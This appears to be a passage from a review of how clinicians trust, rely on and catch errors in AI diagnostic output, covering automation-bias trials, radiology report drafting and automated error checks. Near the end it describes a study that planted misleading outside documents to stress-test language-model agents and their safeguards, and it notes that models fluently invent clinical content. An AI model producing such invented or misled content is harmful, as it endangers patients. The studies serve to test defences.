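Test orders matched the trust ratings better than agreement with the AI's diagnosis did. The clinicians ordered strep tests for more healthy patients with either of the two less trusted versions than with the Centor score. So a clinician can accept an AI's diagnosis and still want it confirmed. A neurologist might write down "Alzheimer's disease" after reading a report but order another biomarker test before prescribing a drug, and a study that recorded only the diagnosis would miss that caution.

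Gomez and colleagues attribute the higher trust in the Centor score to its familiarity and its endorsement by bodies such as the American College of Physicians. This is plausible, but the score may also be trusted because it is simple enough to work out by hand and comes with a measure of its uncertainty. The experiment doesn't show that an AI would be trusted as much if it organized its conclusions under a guideline's headings.

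Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, perhaps because checking the evidence made them wary or because they were already wary.

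### Measuring appropriate reliance

The AI in the strep throat experiment was always right, so a clinician who copied every answer would have had a perfect score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that researchers should measure whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They found 22 studies that did so with objective measures, and 20 of those studies used novices.

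One method requires participants to answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Researchers then look only at the cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first

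Suppose two neurologists each diagnose 100 patients with help from an AI that diagnoses 80 of them correctly. Each neurologist's first answer matches the AI's in 70 cases, of which 60 are right and 10 are wrong. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and in the other 10 only the neurologist is.

| | Neurologist who copies the AI | Neurologist who weighs its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
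| Keeps own correct answer | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Their final accuracy is the same, but only the second neurologist offers any protection against the AI's mistakes. However, neither rate includes the 10 cases where the neurologist and the AI made the same mistake, so neither would improve if a report's findings led the neurologist to correct one of those mistakes.

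Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied these measures to 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

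The second figure means that participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 14% of the time. They were therefore no more willing to switch when the advice was right than when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer, so the figure doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement. On a separate measure of reliance, Küper and colleagues did find a small difference in favour of correct advice. The 139 good switches and 82 bad ones left a net gain of 57 correct answers in 5,352, which matches the reported improvement in accuracy of about one percentage point.

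Counting the two rates separately can also show when an explanation is merely persuasive. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made them follow the AI more whether or not it was right. Past cases also produced the highest agreement in the strep throat experiment, which could only help because the AI made no mistakes, but the same version might have done the most damage if the AI had made some.

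In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words didn't help people reject bad advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the reviews find

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Trust rose in five studies, did not clearly change in three, and could rise or fall depending on the explanation in two. The evidence is weak because all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, one had only two physicians, and another used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust.

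Explanations tended to lower trust when they were complicated or contradictory. Clinicians also skipped explanations they found long, redundant or irrelevant, and sometimes read explanations only to confirm what they already thought. A full structured report is longer than most of the explanations in these studies, so clinicians could well skip parts of it. The readers who hurried through AD-CARE's reports may have skipped a lot.

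*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Ten of these measured how explanations affected trust or similar attitudes. Trust or the similar attitude rose in four studies, fell in three and didn't change in three.

In two of the three studies where trust fell, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so clinicians were right to become more doubtful. In three other comparisons, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice, so the frequent increases in trust that Ud Din and colleagues found in medical imaging are not necessarily an improvement. Trust can also fall too far. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases where trust dropped sharply after clinicians saw an AI make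 mistakes, even though it was performing about as well as expected.

Only five of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Without all three, researchers can't tell whether a report that raised trust also changed decisions, or whether those changes improved performance. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to determine how much trust would be appropriate.

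Trust tracks accuracy if clinicians trust a system's advice less when it is wrong than when it is right. Researchers can check this by asking for a trust rating after every case. The melanoma studies give little reason to think trust tracks accuracy, since clinicians trusted the AI equally whether it reported strong or weak evidence.

### Familiar criteria as authority or as a check

Guideline-aligned reports could make this problem worse. If clinicians trust a conclusion because it comes with criteria they know, a wrong diagnosis under the heading "NIA-AA 2011" may be more convincing than the same diagnosis alone. Developers can also improve a report's format without improving the diagnosis much, as EMAD's developers did when they trained it with rewards. Clinicians who judged EMAD by how well its reports fitted the criteria would have trusted it much more after this training, even though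 its accuracy improved very little.

The counterargument is that clinicians can only check criteria they know. A neurologist who reads "no core features of dementia with Lewy bodies" knows to look for hallucinations and fluctuating alertness, but could do little with a score of 17 on a scale the software had invented, even given a cut-off of 15. Rai and colleagues accept both arguments. They describe agreement with established knowledge as a useful plausibility check on imperfect software, but warn that it can reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They add that software that always fits existing ideas can't reveal anything new.

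None of the studies above tested a guideline format against another way of presenting the same findings. An experiment could have clinicians make a diagnosis, then read a report that gives the AI's conclusion and findings either as a plain list or under named criteria. Some of the AI's conclusions would have to be wrong. The invented figures below show what each side would predict.

| Conclusions accepted | Plain list | Criteria, if they mainly lend authority | Criteria, if they mainly help checking |
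|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| When the AI is wrong | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 80% of the time | 64% | 74% | 69% |

Overall acceptance rises either way, and ratings of trust might too. Only the cases where the AI is wrong separate the two predictions.

The experiment should also include both mistakes that contradict the patient's file and mistakes caused by gaps in the file. Familiar criteria might help clinicians notice a contradiction but give false reassurance when information is missing. In that case, a clinic would need to make sure someone had taken a full history before it used the report.

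## Whether reports help clinicians catch wrong AI output

Whether the neurologist notices a mistake in the system's report on the 76-year-old woman depends largely on what they would need to check the report against.

### Mistakes that a report could expose

A structured report might list an old stroke that isn't on the patient's MRI scan, perhaps because the software processed someone else's images. The neurologist could open the scan and see that there is no stroke. A single-label output such as "Alzheimer's disease dementia, 0.86" lists no scan findings, so the neurologist would have nothing to check against the scan.

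The report might also mark a criterion as met without good evidence. The 2011 NIA-AA criteria require that delirium not explain her symptoms. If the report marked this criterion as met and cited only her MMSE score, the neurologist could see from the report alone that the evidence has little to do with delirium.

Sometimes a report's conclusion doesn't follow from its findings. A report that listed her hallucinations and fluctuating alertness but concluded "probable Alzheimer's dementia" would break the rule about Lewy body features. A neurologist who knows the rule could notice this from the report alone.

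Missing data are harder to spot. If her husband's letter never reached the system, only an entry such as "no history from a relative" in a missing-data field would reveal the gap.

### Why clinicians may still miss them

Verifying a report with 15 statements would take five minutes at 20 seconds each, whereas the readers in the AD-CARE study spent a median of 23 seconds on a whole case. If a system is right 80% of the time, checking its output gives the neurologist no reason to change the diagnosis in four cases out of five. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

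Fluent text can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing. A language model can describe an invented test result as fluently as a real one, and clinicians may take correct terminology as a sign of a sound diagnosis. Even a chart can have this effect. The QReport made raters more confident when they wrongly called a healthy person's scan abnormal.

An error in a finding can also lead to a plausible but wrong conclusion. Suppose software outlines only part of another patient's hippocampus and records a volume of 2.6 millilitres instead of 3.2. If the expected volume is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the w-score becomes −2.3 instead of −0.3. The report then describes atrophy, counts it as evidence for Alzheimer's disease and gives a higher confidence level. Because these statements all agree with each other, a neurologist could catch the mistake only by looking at the scan.

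### Wrong labels and heat maps

Researchers can plant errors in AI output to measure how often clinicians catch them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with only a label, a BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 labels were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

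| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could have checked every suggestion against the mammogram in front of them. Having that evidence was not enough to keep even very experienced radiologists from following wrong suggestions.

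Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI predictions. Several hundred clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states each assessed nine written cases of hospitalized patients, six of them with an AI prediction. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

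Standard predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

These explanations showed what was wrong with the models by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a coloured patch over the bones doesn't explicitly identify bone density as the evidence the model is using. A written report that listed "low bone density" as a reason for the diagnosis might have made the fault easier to recognize, although this study can't show whether it would.

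### When the explanation is in words

A later experiment suggests that written explanations can make it harder for clinicians to catch wrong AI output. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, who had training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, to assess 80 chest X-rays each. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Every participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a short written explanation, and with both.

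The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they read much like the findings section of a report. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

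Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the suggested finding was right. The explanations did the most harm when they were mostly true but the suggestion was wrong. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw the suggestion alone. A dementia report based on everything except the husband's letter could easily combine true findings with a wrong diagnosis in this way.

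Participants didn't recognize the problem. They rated text as the most useful kind of explanation and guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A developer who relied on clinicians' preferences would probably have chosen text explanations.

The combination of text and heat map worked better. When correct suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones, participants who saw both text and heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than with the suggestion alone. This partly supports reports that link each sentence to a place on the scan, as EMAD does. But participants took 43 seconds per image with both, compared with 36 with the suggestion alone, and these explanations covered only one finding.

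### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

More recent trials have inserted errors into longer text. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

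| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

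The trial had no group without AI, so part of this drop may have come from physicians losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Still, the errors lowered their scores considerably, even though the physicians had training in how to judge the advice and chose whether to look at it.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning added to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see the recommendations with or without the warning, again with errors in three of six cases. The warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an estimate of the advice's accuracy in that case, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the estimate.

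Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so we can't tell how much the traffic light contributed. The traffic light is the more promising part for a structured report because it can direct a busy clinician to the cases most worth checking, while a general accuracy figure is the same for every patient.

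Longer reasoning from a model doesn't reliably help clinicians resist bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians, but biased output greatly reduced this benefit. Adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit.

However, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical language model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses. That figure excludes any they overlooked. The cardiologists usually identified such content, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. They often described the inventions as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, so more serious or better hidden ones might be harder to catch.

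An explanation can help even when the person and the AI are both wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that lay readers of radiology reports sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction. The two measures of reliance described earlier would not capture this benefit.

### One diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

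In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group of 24 had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4 output structured in different ways, including any mistakes. The last column of the table below combines the published results for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

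| Output | Radiologists | AI's first diagnosis correct | Change in accuracy from no AI | Wrong first diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (not significant) | 28% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 30 | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points (not significant) | 78% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30% |

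Radiologists did 7.2 points better with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge whether the AI was right. Their figures support this explanation when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with the reasoning (30%) and the plain diagnosis (28%).

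The reasoning group may have done better for other reasons. Its advice was correct in one more case out of 20, and its members were somewhat more willing to follow correct advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still found an advantage for the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

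The ranked list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. In three of them, the right diagnosis was lower on the list, but radiologists usually chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel that nothing is missing. This complicates FDA's preference for software that offers several options. For example, a list of possible dementias that omitted Lewy body disease could discourage a neurologist from considering it.

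### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Structured reports often cite a source for each statement. This can help a clinician check the statement, but it can also make a wrong conclusion look well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians and a system called CORA, which answers questions with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. For each of 16 questions, the physicians answered alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and then gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant CORA's mistakes.

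The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When only the physician or only the AI was right at first, the physicians' behaviour depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

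On average, citations were a useful signal of whether CORA's answer was right. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who checked the citations found one that supported its answer, and on 66% of the other questions. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had the correct answer abandoned it about two thirds of the time.

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to consider a citation supportive. Still, the pattern suggests that grounding works as a check only when clinicians can recognize a source that is relevant but doesn't justify the conclusion. The woman's abnormal amyloid test would be such a source if a report cited it as evidence that Alzheimer's disease alone explains her symptoms.

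### Radiologists editing AI drafts

In radiology, a clinician may edit and sign an AI-written draft, and must catch any errors in it. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a crossover study in which one radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans. They edited either a standard template for a normal scan or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

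The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds when readers started from AI drafts. An experienced radiologist who reviewed the signed reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the others (about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29). The difference was not statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but only about 15 of the drafts that readers edited contained planted errors, far too few to show that readers caught such errors reliably.

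The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. The highlighting would have drawn attention to an invented nodule but not to a real one the draft had left out.

Many of the corrections radiologists make to AI-drafted reports add missing findings. In *MAIRA-2* (2024), a paper on a system that drafts chest X-ray reports, a review of 20 reports led to 25 corrections. Twelve added a missing finding, 11 changed a phrase and two deleted one. The missing findings included rib fractures that explained a patient's chest pain.

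Even specialists looking for errors may not report them all. In *RadMatch* (2026), a paper on scoring radiology reports, four radiologists searched reports for errors without knowing how many the researchers had added. They logged an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four added errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. They rarely raised false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with none added. Differences of opinion about what counts as an error may explain some of the shortfall.

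Most of these experiments include far more errors than a good system would make. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 4.6% of AI drafts had a critical error, compared with 3.0% of reports written by radiologists. A radiologist who sees a critical error in about one of every 20 drafts may check less carefully than a participant who sees one in half of them.

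### Automatic checks

Software can check every report, and fixed fields make this much easier. A program can compare stated values with the patient's record, as the diabetes system DIASENTINEL does. It can also apply a criterion as a rule. For example, if the report lists a core feature of Lewy body disease and concludes "probable Alzheimer's dementia", the program can flag the conclusion. Neither check requires a language model if the report stores findings and conclusions as coded entries.

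Language models can find many contradictions in free text. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 to check 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists had found at least one error in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained one. In 1,000 reports, it would flag nearly all of the 46 with errors and about five without.

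Qwen3 was better at finding wrong units and misused words than contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. It identified 93% of those contradictions, but a quarter of the contradictions it reported did not match the senior radiologists' labels. On 300 reports with known errors, it found and correctly categorized 96% of the errors, while three other radiologists managed 45% to 67%. The radiologists took about a minute per report and Qwen3 took six seconds. (A radiologist who noticed an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit.)

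All of these errors were visible in the text. The senior radiologists didn't look at the scans, so a tumour missing from the report could not count as an error, and Qwen3 could not have detected it. The 99% figure doesn't cover such omissions.

Software needs separate evidence from the image to detect errors in a report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a system in which an image classifier scores nine findings and a small language model compares the scores with the report. If the score for fluid around the lungs is high but the report doesn't mention fluid, the language model flags a possible omission.

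Cheng and colleagues tested this by pairing two reports with two sets of scores in all four combinations, two consistent and two inconsistent, so a program that used only the reports or only the scores would be right half the time. Their language model classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules. Both methods did about equally well on omissions, and the model's advantage came from interpreting how a report described a finding. On a second set that included reports with more ambiguous wording, the model classified 93.4% correctly and the keyword rules 75.3%.

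These percentages measure how well the model detects disagreement between the report and the classifier's scores. If the report and the classifier both miss the fluid, they will agree and the model will flag nothing. A dementia system would have the same problem if it checked a hippocampal volume against the tool that measured it. The check would need a second tool, or a person who looked at the outline of the hippocampus.

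Automatic checks are weakest against false information that looks properly sourced. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six language models write radiology documents, such as summaries for cancer meetings, in 48 invented scenarios. Most scenarios also had a version in which an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The researchers counted attempts with at least one serious error, meaning one that could immediately affect patient care.

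| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Plus fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Plus fixed rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |

The fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited source existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. The effect of the rules alone could have been due to chance, but the two safeguards together prevented about a third of the serious errors. About two thirds of the actions they blocked were correct. In practice, each of these false alarms would require another attempt by the model or a human review.

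With both safeguards, 17.4% of attempts involving a misleading document still ended in a serious error. Across the experiment, the models opened the misleading document equally often whether or not they then made a serious error. In these scenarios, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited the misleading document. The models had found the document but misjudged it, and a check that only confirmed the citation would have passed those statements. For two of the six models, the researchers also tried a larger model as the checker, but this did not reduce errors further.

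A memory clinic could face the same problem with an old referral letter stating that the 76-year-old woman has never had hallucinations. A report could quote and cite the letter correctly, apply the criteria without a mistake, and still miss Lewy body disease. A check for conflicting sources might catch the error if the system also had her husband's account.

### Which errors become easier to see

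The experiments above tested labels, heat maps, short explanations and drafts. None tested whether clinicians catch more errors with a guideline-aligned report than with its label alone, so the table is a judgement based on related evidence.

| Error | What would reveal it | Likely effect of a structured report |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion breaks the stated criteria | The report itself | Much easier to see, and software can flag it |
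| Criterion marked as met without support | The report and the record | Easier to see if each criterion cites its evidence |
| Stated value differs from the record | The record | Easier to see, and software can flag it |
| Finding contradicts the scan | The scan | Easier to see, but only if someone looks at the scan |
| Wrong measurement used throughout | The outline on the scan or a second measurement | Often hidden, because the rest of the report agrees with it |
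| False statement in a cited document | Another source | Often hidden, because the citation is accurate |
| Missing history or finding | The patient, a relative or the scan | Hidden unless the report marks what is missing |

Missing information is probably the most serious of these for dementia, because the deciding evidence may be something only a relative can report. Structuring a report can itself cause omissions. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), software transferred free-text radiology reports into templates. Residents found unsupported content in only 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports, but incomplete transcription was the main error in 63 of the 100 reports that the software had transferred least accurately.

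Developers can reduce this risk by having the software mark each required finding as present, denied or not assessed, as PsyDARA does. The software could then withhold a firm diagnosis until hallucinations and fluctuating alertness had been assessed. A report that left those fields blank could look complete and make a full history seem unnecessary, whereas a neurologist given only a label would probably take one anyway.
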